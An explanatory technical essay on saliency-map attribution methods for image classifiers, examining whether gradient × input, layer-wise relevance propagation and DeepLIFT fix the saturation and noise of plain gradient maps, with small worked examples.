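# Saturated and Noisy Gradients: Whether the Fixes to Saliency Maps Made Them More Faithful

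## Gradient maps and their two faults

A saliency map is a heatmap that shows which parts of an input mattered to a neural network's output. The input is usually a photograph and the network an image classifier, which assigns each photograph to one of a fixed set of classes such as "gazelle" or "soup bowl". Each pixel gets a score for how much it mattered, and pixels with higher scores appear brighter on the map. Any procedure that produces such scores is called an attribution method.

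Engineers use the maps to look for mistakes in a classifier. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) imagined a doctor using one to see which part of a scan led a diagnostic network to its result. Both uses depend on the map accurately showing what the network responded to.

The simplest attribution method takes the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. This method has two well-known faults. The gradient can be close to zero at a feature that plainly matters (saturation), and the resulting map tends to look speckled (noise). Between 2014 and 2017, researchers published several replacements, the best known of which are guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Their maps mostly look better than the plain gradient's, but it is much less clear that they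 describe the network more accurately.

### From an image to a class score

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels on a side has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. The nonlinear function is usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

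The last layer outputs one number per class, called a class score or logit and written $S_c(x)$ for class $c$ and image $x$. A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually outputs a thousand of these scores. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. A final softmax step often converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

The gradient of $S_c$ with respect to $x$ is a list of 150,528 slopes. Each slope is the rate at which the class score changes when one input number increases very slightly and all the others stay fixed. A slope of 3 means that adding 0.001 to that number would raise the score by about 0.003.

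Computing all the slopes takes a single backward pass, the same operation used to adjust the weights in training. It starts at the class score and works back towards the pixels, multiplying by the weights as it goes. At each ReLU, the slope passes through if the ReLU's input was positive and becomes zero otherwise. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives an example with four ReLUs. Their inputs are 1, 0, −1 and −10, and the slopes passed back to them are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1, so only the 0.4 passes through.

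### The map of 2013

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this list of slopes into a picture. They start with a linear model, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, in which the size of each weight in $w_c$ determines how much the corresponding pixel can change the score. A deep network is far from linear, but near any image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that approximation are the gradient at $I_0$. So one can read the gradient as though it were the weights of a linear model.

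To get one value per pixel they dropped the signs and kept the largest of the three colour slopes:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{c \in \{R,G,B\}} \left| \frac{\partial S}{\partial I_{i,j,c}} \right|$$

They also offered a second interpretation of the same quantity, in which a bright pixel is one that needs to change very little to change the score a lot. They expected such pixels to lie on the object.

They took the derivative of the raw class score rather than the softmax probability. They explained this choice when describing a companion technique, which generates an artificial image that maximises a class's score. Their reason was that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of the *other* classes fall. Later writers are less strict, and the tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) allows either the score or the probability.

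They used the maps to locate objects. Their network had learned from 1.2 million images labelled only by class, with no boxes or outlines marking the objects. For each test image they computed the map for a predicted class, then took the pixels above the 95th percentile of saliency as samples of the object's colours and those below the 30th percentile as samples of the background's. They gave both sets to GraphCut, an existing program that divides an image by colour, and used a box around the largest connected piece of foreground as their answer. In the localisation contest of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, this method had an error of 46.4 per cent, with five guesses allowed per image. The winner had 29.9 per cent. Their own entry from the year before, which had learned from marked locations, had 50.0 per cent.

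That is a respectable result for a method with no location data. It supports the claim that high-gradient pixels tend to fall on the object, often enough for a colour-segmentation program to grow the rest of the object from them, but it does not bear on whether the network relied on those pixels. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, a map that correctly highlighted the water would have done badly in this contest. The paper's other evidence is a page of example maps, each averaged over ten cropped and mirrored copies of a test image. To the authors' credit, the test images were selected at random. No experiment altered the bright pixels to see how the score changed.

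The reasoning also has a gap. The gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of $I_0$. That is enough in a linear model, where the slope is the same everywhere, but in a deep network the slope can change away from $I_0$, so the gradient may not show how the output responds to larger changes in the input.

### Saturation

The smallest example of this comes from Sundararajan and colleagues. Take a network with one input and one ReLU:

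$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

At $x = 0$ the ReLU receives 1 and returns 1, so $f = 0$. The output rises to 0.5 at $x = 0.5$ and to 1 at $x = 1$. At $x = 2$ the ReLU receives −1 and returns 0, so the output is still 1. The function is flat from $x = 1$ upwards.

Moving $x$ from 0 to 2 therefore raised the output from 0 to 1, and since $x$ is the only input, it must get all the credit. But the gate is shut at $x = 2$, so the slope there is exactly zero and a gradient map would leave $x$ dark. This problem is called saturation. A feature that raised the output has a gradient near zero because the output has levelled off at the current input.

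This complaint depends on comparing the input with a second point, $x = 0$. Such a reference input is called a baseline. It represents the absence of features, and for photographs it is usually a black image. Given a baseline, we can require the scores to add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness (also "summation to delta", "conservation" and, in game theory, "efficiency"). Here completeness requires that $x$ get a score of 1, but the plain gradient gives it 0.

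The problem is worse with two inputs. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), the second DeepLIFT paper, describes a small network whose output stops rising once the sum of its two inputs passes 1. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero for each. Switching off either one also leaves the output unchanged, because the other is enough to keep it at its maximum. Deleting features one at a time, the obvious experimental check, therefore misses both inputs as well.

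Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who gave the one-ReLU example, had earlier found the same flattening in a real network. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), they tested GoogleNet, a 22-layer ImageNet classifier, on thirty random photographs. They brightened each photograph in steps from black to its full brightness and recorded the probability of the top class. For all thirty, the curve rose and then went flat, and for most of them it was flat by a fifth of full brightness. Some flattening is expected because the softmax squashes large values, but the raw class scores and the activity of the intermediate layers also levelled off.

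I would not rely on the brightness curves alone, since a dimmed photograph keeps its edges and shapes, and a good classifier should be fairly indifferent to dimming. For one photograph, though, they also tracked the average size of the gradient, which shrank to nearly zero at full brightness. They guess that the gradients for important features are large early in training and shrink once the network has learned those features well. If so, better training does not remove the problem.

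That photograph shows a reflex camera, and GoogleNet gave the right label a probability of 0.9938. The brightest pixels of the gradient map lay mostly to the left of and above the camera. When the authors blacked out those regions and ran the image again, the probability rose to 0.9966, which suggests the network was not relying on them. This is only one image, chosen by the authors, but it also shows how saturation can distort a map in places where nothing has saturated. A heatmap displays relative values, so when the slopes on the camera shrink towards zero, small slopes elsewhere become the brightest parts of the map.

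### Noise

Gradient maps also contain gradient noise. They show some brightness around the object, but they also have bright and dark specks all over, even where a person sees nothing relevant.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, plotted how unstable the gradient at a single pixel can be. They gradually added one pattern of random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to an image. The first and last images look identical to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. At each step they computed the derivatives of the class score with respect to one pixel's red, green and blue values, then divided them by the largest entry in the whole gradient so that changes in negligible values would not look important. The three derivatives still swing sharply as the noise is added. The same pixel can therefore be bright on the map of one photograph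 and dark on the map of another that looks identical.

Smilkov and colleagues left open whether this is an error. The scattered pixels may be central to how the network decides, or the swings may be meaningless local variation in a function with many creases, and the plot cannot show which. Each derivative is the correct slope at its point, but it is a poor guide to how the network behaves over a neighbourhood of similar images, which is what most people want to know.

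Saturation and noise are different faults. Saturation hides features that matter, as the one-ReLU example proves. Noise marks features that seem not to matter, but that judgment depends on a person's idea of what a gazelle classifier ought to use. Fixing noise also doesn't necessarily fix saturation. The average slope of $f$ over a hundred points close to $x = 2$ is still zero, because all hundred slopes are zero.

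*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) groups the successors by the fault they address. It lists SmoothGrad under methods for discontinuous gradients, and LRP, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input under methods for saturation, though the placement of gradient × input is doubtful.

### Multiplying by the input

Gradient × input is what the name suggests. Multiply each slope by the value of the input element it belongs to:

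$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explained it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. If the slope stayed constant as $x_i$ went to zero, the output would fall by exactly $x_i$ times the slope.

In a linear model the slope is constant, so the product of slope and input is the right thing to compute. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with an investment example in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Suppose that a person's capital in ten years is $C = 1.05 x_1 + 10 x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts she puts into two investments, and that she puts \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would add more to her capital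 in the second investment. But \$105,000 of her eventual \$115,000 comes from the first, so the products rank the investments in the opposite order. Only the products add up to the total, so only they are complete (with a baseline of zero). Someone who asks why a classifier gave *this* label to *this* image is usually asking how much each part of the image contributed to the output.

For $f$ at $x = 2$, the input is 2 and the slope is 0, so their product is 0, but completeness requires 1. Multiplying by the input does nothing to fix the saturation, although *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) also describes it as able to address the problem.

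The claim does hold for ReLU networks without biases (the constants that a layer adds to its sums). In these networks, doubling the input doubles every activation, so the score cannot level off between black and the full image, and gradient × input adds up exactly to the score. The flat stretch in $f$ comes from its two constant 1s. GoogleNet's class scores did level off between black and the full image, so it is not one of these networks.

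Multiplication also hides any pixel whose value is zero, however much the network depends on it. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background. If black is coded as 0, the map will never highlight the ball, even when the classifier correctly finds it. If white is coded as 0, the map will never highlight the background. Many networks, including the one Simonyan and colleagues used, first subtract the average training image from the input, so the hidden pixels are those that match the average.

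The method caught on partly because its maps are sharper, and Ancona and colleagues say that sharpness was the original motive for it. Some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. If the image has a hard edge between black and white, the product of the image and the gradient can have an edge there too, even when the gradient has none.

### Good looks and faithfulness

An edge detector is a classical image-processing tool that draws a line wherever brightness changes abruptly. Given a photograph of a bird, it produces a clean outline of the bird. Adebayo and colleagues compared such outlines with saliency maps and found them similar enough that an outline could pass for a good saliency map. But the edge detector doesn't use the network, so its outline stays the same if the classifier is replaced or removed. They noted the risk of confirmation bias. An observer who already believes that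 the network recognised a bird by its shape will take an outline of the shape as an explanation.

Visual appeal is how sharp, clean and sensible a map looks to a person, regardless of what the network does. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the network computes and uses. A faithful map can also look wrong to people. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recalls a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful map for that classifier would highlight the snow and leave the animal dark, and most people would think the method had failed.

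People mostly did judge maps by their looks. Smilkov and colleagues, who considered quantitative evaluation an unsolved problem, favoured maps that highlighted the object and not the background, a standard that the snow map fails. Ancona and colleagues objected that this rewards methods for matching the viewer's expectations over methods that may track the network more closely. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still repeats the warning, beginning its own sanity check with the point about edge detectors.

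Judging a map by its faithfulness is harder because nobody has the correct scores to compare it with. Wang and colleagues point out that there is only one output to explain but an unknown score for every input element, so infinitely many sets of scores would add up correctly. One can delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and see whether the network's output falls, but deletion also makes the image unlike anything in the training data, and that may be what lowers the output. And when a map looks wrong, the fault may lie with the network, which could be relying on irrelevant features.

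We can ask four questions about each successor to the plain gradient. Which of the two faults did its inventors mean to fix? How does the computation affect that fault in an example small enough to check by hand? What evidence did they publish with it, and did that evidence show that the maps were faithful or only that they looked good? What did other people find when they tested it later?

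## Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the pixels while keeping the total fixed. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the whole score at the output unit and divide it among the units of the layer below. They then divide each unit's share among the units of the next layer down, and repeat this until they reach the image. They call these shares relevance, and count positive relevance as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it.

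Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) was designed to write the score $f(x)$ as a sum of pixel contributions, not to fix saturation or noise. The original paper objects that the gradient at $x$ has no direct relationship to the value of $f$ at $x$. In its setting a positive score means that the class is present, so an explanation should account for the distance between the image and the boundary where the score is zero. The gradient at the image need not point towards the nearest part of that boundary. The paper mentions saturation in a remark on how ReLU networks differ from networks built on the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), but later papers, including *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, classified LRP as a method for saturation.

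### Rules for dividing the score

The defining constraint is that every layer holds the same total:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_p R_p^{(1)}$$

Here $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $l$, and layer 1 is the image. This constraint allows some very poor explanations. For example, Bach and colleagues consider dividing a linear classifier's score among the pixels in proportion to the absolute size of each pixel's term. The shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign as the score, so no pixel can count as evidence against the answer. LRP therefore also needs a rule for dividing relevance, and the 2015 paper offers several.

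Let $a_i$ be the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight from it to unit $j$ in the layer above. Unit $i$ then adds $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to the sum at $j$, and the full sum, with the bias $b_j$, is $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$. The basic rule pays each unit in proportion to what it added:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

If three units contribute 3, 2 and −1 to a higher unit's input of 4, they receive 75, 50 and −25 per cent of that unit's relevance. Each unit's relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the units above it.

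This rule has two problems. The bias takes a share $b_j / z_j$ of the relevance, which never reaches the image unless we explicitly spread it over the inputs. The shares also far exceed the relevance itself when large contributions nearly cancel. If two units contribute 10 and −9.9, the sum is 0.1 and their shares are 100 and −99 times the relevance.

The epsilon rule puts a small constant $\varepsilon$ in the denominator to keep it away from zero:

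$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the shares of 100 and −99 shrink to about 9.1 and −9. Most of the relevance is lost when the sum is small but very little when it is large, so the total is no longer quite conserved.

The alpha-beta rule avoids the cancellation by normalising positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

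The superscripts mark the positive and negative parts. (Bach and colleagues wrote a plus sign between the terms and made $\beta$ negative, so their setting of 2 and −1 is $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ in the notation of later papers.) Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ discards the negative contributions. This positive-only rule is also called the $z^+$-rule, and Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backprop use it. It assumes that the input contains no evidence against the class, but Ancona and colleagues found that this assumption failed in their tasks.

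Bach and colleagues compared the rules by eye on photographs, using an existing ImageNet classifier. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the maps had the finest grain and the most negative relevance. With $\varepsilon = 100$ they were coarser, and with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ they were mostly positive. The choice of rule therefore affects how speckled a map looks, although nobody had proposed the rules to control speckle.

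The layer-wise relevance propagation paper includes some heatmaps that a person would not have drawn. For a tabby cat, relevance fell on the fur but also on the road under the cat, which had a similar colour and texture. The busy wallpaper behind a table lamp got little relevance, so the maps were not simply tracing edges. The researchers also changed high-relevance pixels in handwritten digits and found that the classifier's score fell. This was an early removal test, but it compared the results with changing random and low-relevance pixels, not pixels chosen by a gradient map. They said they did not know how to judge a heatmap except by looking at it.

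### A network with two hidden units

The rules can disagree even in a network small enough to work through by hand. Take the inputs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, two hidden ReLUs and no biases:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - 0.5x_2) = 1, \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 3, \qquad y = 2h_1 + h_2 = 5$$

At the output, $h_1$ supplies 2 and $h_2$ supplies 3, so those are their relevances under both the basic rule and the positive-only rule.

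The sum at $h_1$ is 1, with 2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$. The relevance of $h_1$ is 2, so the basic rule assigns twice that, 4, to $x_1$ and −2 to $x_2$. The positive-only rule ignores the −1 and assigns all of the relevance to $x_1$. The sum at $h_2$ has no negative part, so both rules split its relevance of 3 into 1 and 2.

| Rule | Passed down by $h_1$ | Passed down by $h_2$ | Scores of $(x_1, x_2)$ |
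|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (4, −2) | (1, 2) | (5, 0) |
| Positive-only | (2, 0) | (1, 2) | (3, 2) |

Both results add up to 5, so both satisfy completeness. Switching the inputs on one at a time from zero does not settle which is right either, because the contributions depend on the order. If $x_1$ comes first, the output rises from 0 to 5 and $x_2$ then adds nothing, which matches (5, 0). If $x_2$ comes first, it raises the output to 2 and $x_1$ adds the other 3, which matches (3, 2). This match does not hold in general, but it means that neither result is plainly wrong here. The results differ because $x_2$ raises the output through $h_2$ and lowers it by the same amount through $h_1$. The basic rule counts both effects, which cancel, while the positive-only rule counts only the increase.

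With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, even the total relevance is wrong. The output unit has no negative contributions to offset the doubled positive ones, so it passes 10 down to the hidden layer. When $\beta$ is above zero, the alpha-beta rule conserves relevance only at units that receive both positive and negative contributions.

### The basic rule and gradient × input

The slope of $y$ with respect to $x_1$ is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, and with respect to $x_2$ it is $2 \times (-0.5) + 1 = 0$. Multiplying each slope by its input gives (5, 0), the same result as the basic rule.

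This holds for ReLU networks in general. Shrikumar and colleagues proved it by following relevance down two layers, from a unit $k$ through the active units $j$ to a unit $i$:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j} \cdot \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{a_k} R_k = a_i \left( \sum_j w_{ij} w_{jk} \right) \frac{R_k}{a_k}$$

The middle activation $a_j$ appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels. The relevance of the output unit equals its own value, so $R_k / a_k = 1$. This leaves the activation $a_i$ times a sum of products of weights, and that sum is the gradient. The same cancellation happens at every further layer.

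The proof needs four conditions. The stabiliser $\varepsilon$ must be zero (or vanishingly small), the denominators must include the biases, the relevance must start from the class score rather than the softmax probability, and the nonlinear function's slope must equal its output divided by its input. Shrikumar and colleagues require only that the function be piecewise linear, which is slightly too weak. For example, a unit that rises in a straight line to 1 and then stays flat is piecewise linear, but at an input of 3 its slope is 0, while LRP uses its output divided by its input, which is 1/3.

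Ancona and colleagues show that LRP with the epsilon rule equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the slope $f'(z)$ of each nonlinear function is replaced by the ratio $f(z)/z$. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Ancona and colleagues credit the ReLU result to Shrikumar and colleagues and to Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, a paper on how irrelevant signals in the input distort explanations. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, say that all the other rules more or less build on the basic rule.

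The basic rule therefore has the same weaknesses as gradient × input in these networks, and it too gives zero relevance to any pixel with the value zero. Bach and colleagues avoided that problem in one experiment by coding the white pixels of handwritten digits as −1 instead of 0, so blank areas could receive relevance. Their maps for a "4" put strong positive relevance on the gap at the top of the digit, where a "9" would have a closing stroke.

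### Whether LRP escapes saturation

Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, counted LRP among the methods that avoid the zero-gradient problem, but rejected it because two networks that compute the same function can get different LRP maps. Shrikumar and colleagues, who proposed DeepLIFT, thought LRP did have the zero-gradient problem, because if LRP reduces to gradient × input, it fails wherever the gradient is zero.

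We can test both claims on the one-ReLU function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$. The ReLU is off and contributes 0, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the constant. The constant therefore receives all the relevance and $x$ receives none, although completeness requires $x$ to receive 1. The epsilon and alpha-beta rules give the same result, because every rule assigns relevance to units in proportion to their contributions, and a ReLU that is off contributes nothing to the sums above it.

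Bach and colleagues permit spreading the constant's share over the inputs, which would give $x$ its score of 1. But $x$ would get that score only because it is the sole input, and would get the same score in a network that ignored it.

The result is different for tanh units, which flatten out near 1 for large inputs. At $z = 3$, tanh has a value of 0.995 and a slope of about 0.01, so for a network consisting of that one unit, gradient × input gives a score of about 0.03. LRP replaces the slope with the ratio $0.995 / 3 \approx 0.33$, so its score is 0.995, the entire output. As Ancona and colleagues point out, $f(z)/z$ is the average slope between 0 and $z$ for any function that passes through the origin. LRP is in effect comparing each unit with a baseline of zero, and using the average slope keeps the score from shrinking when the unit saturates.

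The sigmoid equals 0.5 at 0, so near 0 the ratio of its output to its input can be far larger than its slope. At $z = 0.01$, the ratio is about 50 and the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful maps for sigmoid networks. They suspect the cause is these large ratios, which concentrate the scores on a few features.

LRP avoids the saturation problem in tanh units but not in ReLUs, so each side is right about a different kind of network. The dispute is mostly about image classifiers built from ReLUs, and for those Shrikumar and colleagues have the stronger argument.

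### How positive-only maps lose the class

The positive-only rule is not equivalent to gradient × input, and its maps are usually smoother. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) showed that these maps can be almost independent of the class they are supposed to explain.

Their argument starts by writing each backward step as a matrix. In the two-unit network, the positive-only rule takes relevance from the hidden layer to the inputs like this:

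$$\begin{pmatrix} R_{x_1} \\ R_{x_2} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1/3 \\ 0 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} R_{h_1} \\ R_{h_2} \end{pmatrix}$$

Each column shows how one hidden unit divides its relevance. The class determines how much relevance $h_1$ and $h_2$ start with. If both amounts are positive, the result lies between the two columns, so $x_2$ can't receive more than two thirds of the total.

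Each further layer multiplies the product by another matrix with no negative entries. The new columns are positive mixtures of the previous ones, so they lie closer together. Suppose ten layers in a row divided relevance by the fractions above. One unit of relevance entering at the first position would come out as (1, 0), and one entering at the second would come out as about (0.98, 0.02), so the result would barely depend on where the relevance entered.

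In the limit, all the columns point the same way, and the product is a rank-one matrix, $C = c\gamma^T$. Multiplying it by any vector $v$ gives $c(\gamma^T v)$, the fixed pattern $c$ times a number. Because heatmaps are rescaled for display, the layers near the output can then change only the sign of the map. Sixt and colleagues proved that the product converges to rank one if the sequence of matrices converges to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. This guarantee doesn't hold for matrices with negative entries, because their columns can point in opposing directions.

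Real networks have a finite number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how close they come to this limit. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with two sets of random numbers, propagated both sets backwards, and computed the cosine of the angle between the results. A cosine of 1 means that both sets produced the same pattern. They tested 200 images on each of three classifiers: a six-layer network trained on small pictures, and the much larger ImageNet networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

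Of the tested methods that alter the backward pass, only the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT avoided convergence. The rest reached a cosine of at least 0.99. The positive-only rule was among the fastest to converge, and its median cosine was within a millionth of 1 even in the six-layer network. The popular setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ also converged, despite its negative entries. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50.

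They also gave VGG-16 a photograph of a cat and a dog, and computed one positive-only map for "Persian cat" and another for "King Charles spaniel". The two maps look the same. Across the test images, the converging methods produced nearly identical maps for the correct class and a random class, with a structural similarity close to 1 (where 1 means identical). The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

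Sixt and colleagues also ran tests that scramble the trained weights, but objections to those tests do not apply to the cosine measure or the comparison between classes, which leave the weights unchanged. The team suggests that few people had noticed the problem because the standard datasets mostly show one object per picture, and because it is easy to blame the network when a map looks odd.

Sufficiently large values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ prevented the convergence and made the maps depend on the class again, but the maps were then rather noisy. In the alpha-beta family, at least, the settings that gave clean maps also discarded information about the decision.

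A map that ignores the class can still be useful. Such a map still depends on the image and the early layers, and Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that this may be enough for a task such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features predict the disease and little in the image is evidence against it. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that methods of this kind have exposed spurious correlations, and argues that their maps represent the input information used in the decision, not scores for the inputs. That description may be fair, but if the maps for "cat" and "dog" are identical, they don't help explain why the network chose one over the other.

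### Different rules for different layers

LRP's developers had noticed the weak response to class before Sixt and colleagues explained it. In 2019 Kohlbrenner and colleagues, including Binder and Samek from the original paper, recommended mixing the rules. The basic or epsilon rule handles the dense layers near the output, where every unit connects to every unit below, and the alpha-beta rule handles the convolutional layers, whose units each take input from a small patch. This preserves the signs in the layers that separate the classes and leaves the smoothing to the layers further down. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes using such a mixture on microscope images of tissue, with $\varepsilon = 1$ in the dense layer.

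Sixt and colleagues tested this mixture too. It helped on VGG-16, because the maps now changed when the later layers changed. But convergence began again as soon as the alpha-beta rule was applied. The dense layers could brighten or dim whole areas of the map, but the fine detail inside each area stayed the same. A user could reasonably use such a map to find the region that supported a class, but not to interpret the outlines within it.

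The mixture did not solve the problem on ResNet-50, which averages its last convolutional layer over the whole image before the final dense layer. In the backward pass, the averaging step assigns the same vector to each of the 7 × 7 positions, so the dense layer cannot weight one area more than another.

Another proposed fix subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen class. Sixt and colleagues object that this does not remove the convergence. When two maps are almost equal, subtracting one from the other leaves a small remainder.

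A more recent response comes from the two Berlin institutions where LRP began, the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and the Technical University. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) recasts the backward pass as a game between two players who choose a route from the output to the input. The probabilities of the routes describe the whole calculation, and the heatmap is a projection of it onto the pixels. When the researchers scrambled a network's weights layer by layer, the route probabilities of the trained and scrambled networks stayed distinguishable even where the heatmaps looked alike. This is good evidence that LRP's internal calculation depends on the weights. It also shows that the difference between the networks can be lost in the step from routes to the heatmap, which is all that most users see.

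### Transformers

The 2015 rules assume layers that add up weighted inputs and apply a simple function to each sum. A vision transformer, by contrast, cuts the photograph into patches and repeatedly updates each patch's features with a weighted average over all the patches. It computes those weights, called attention, from the image itself. *Playing the Network Backward* names the attention weights and a step called LayerNorm as two components that break conservation.

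LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a patch's features and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the features also doubles the mean and standard deviation, so the output stays the same (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). The output is therefore flat along the line from zero to the current features, which is a form of saturation built into the architecture. The gradient × input scores for such a function always add up to zero, however much the features matter.

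The usual remedy is to treat LayerNorm's mean and standard deviation as constants during the backward pass, which makes the layer linear. Conservative propagation (2022) and DAVE (2026) also freeze the attention weights and send relevance only through the features being averaged, while AttnLRP (2024) also sends relevance through the calculation of the weights. Freezing the weights is simpler, but the resulting map cannot show what in the image made the network attend where it did.

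*Playing the Network Backward* freezes the attention weights and compares methods on ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer. A modified alpha-beta rule placed relevance on the labelled object better than every competitor, including the rules designed for transformers. Handling the attention blocks with the ordinary gradient instead lowered its localisation score from 0.711 to 0.624.

The researchers had chosen that configuration because it localised well, which somewhat inflates the figure of 0.711. As in the 2013 ImageNet contest, a localisation score also penalises a map that correctly shows the model's reliance on the background.

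## DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) is the successor aimed most directly at saturation. It replaces the slope at each unit with the difference between the unit's activation on the actual input and its activation on a baseline, called the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues introduced the method in 2016, and three of them revised it a year later in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*.

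### Multipliers and the first two rules

The user picks a reference input and runs it through the network, which gives every unit a reference activation. Write $\Delta x$ for a unit's activation on the actual input minus its reference activation, and $\Delta t$ for the same difference at the output. DeepLIFT divides $\Delta t$ into contributions $C$ from the inputs:

$$\sum_i C_{x_i t} = \Delta t$$

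This is completeness, imposed from the start. To compute the contributions, DeepLIFT uses multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the difference that produced it, $m_{xt} = C_{xt} / \Delta x$. It resembles a derivative, except that it covers the whole distance from the reference and not an infinitesimal step. Multipliers also obey a chain rule like the one for derivatives. For an input $x$ that affects the output $t$ through the units $y_j$,

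$$m_{xt} = \sum_j m_{x y_j} \, m_{y_j t}$$

Given the multipliers for each step, one backward pass therefore gives the multipliers for all the inputs. Multiplying each input's multiplier by its $\Delta x$ gives that input's score.

DeepLIFT uses two rules to find the multiplier for each step. The Linear rule covers weighted sums, where the multiplier is the weight. The bias is the same for the input and the reference, so it cancels out of the difference. Koenen and Wright point out that this is why DeepLIFT, unlike LRP, does not lose part of the score to biases.

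The Rescale rule covers functions of one variable, such as the ReLU, tanh and sigmoid. Its multiplier is $\Delta y / \Delta x$, the average slope between the reference and the actual value. If the two nearly coincide, the division becomes unstable, so DeepLIFT uses the ordinary derivative instead. LRP's basic rule also amounts to using an average slope, but always measured from zero.

### The saturated network

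The 2017 paper's example of saturation is the two-input network from the first section:

$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$$

Call the sum inside the ReLU $z$ and the ReLU's output $h$. With both inputs at 1 and a reference of (0, 0), the values are:

| | Reference (0, 0) | Input (1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| $h$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $y$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Gradients and single deletions assign no importance to either input. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the ReLU a multiplier of $-1 / -2 = 0.5$. The steps before and after the ReLU each have a weight of −1, so the multiplier from each input to the output is $(-1) \times 0.5 \times (-1) = 0.5$. Each input differs from its reference by 1 and therefore gets a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to the change in $y$.

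The same calculation works for the one-input function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, where LRP and gradient × input both gave $x$ a score of 0. The multiplier is again 0.5 and the difference is 2, so the score is 1, as completeness requires.

### A jump at a threshold

Gradients also change abruptly. A single ReLU with a bias of −10 outputs $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$. At $x = 9.9$, the output is 0, and gradient × input and the Rescale rule both give $x$ a score of 0. At $x = 10.1$, the output is only 0.1, but the slope has jumped from 0 to 1, so gradient × input gives $x$ a score of 10.1 and the bias a score of −10. With a reference of 0, the Rescale rule gives $x$ a score of 0.1, which is the change in the output from its reference value.

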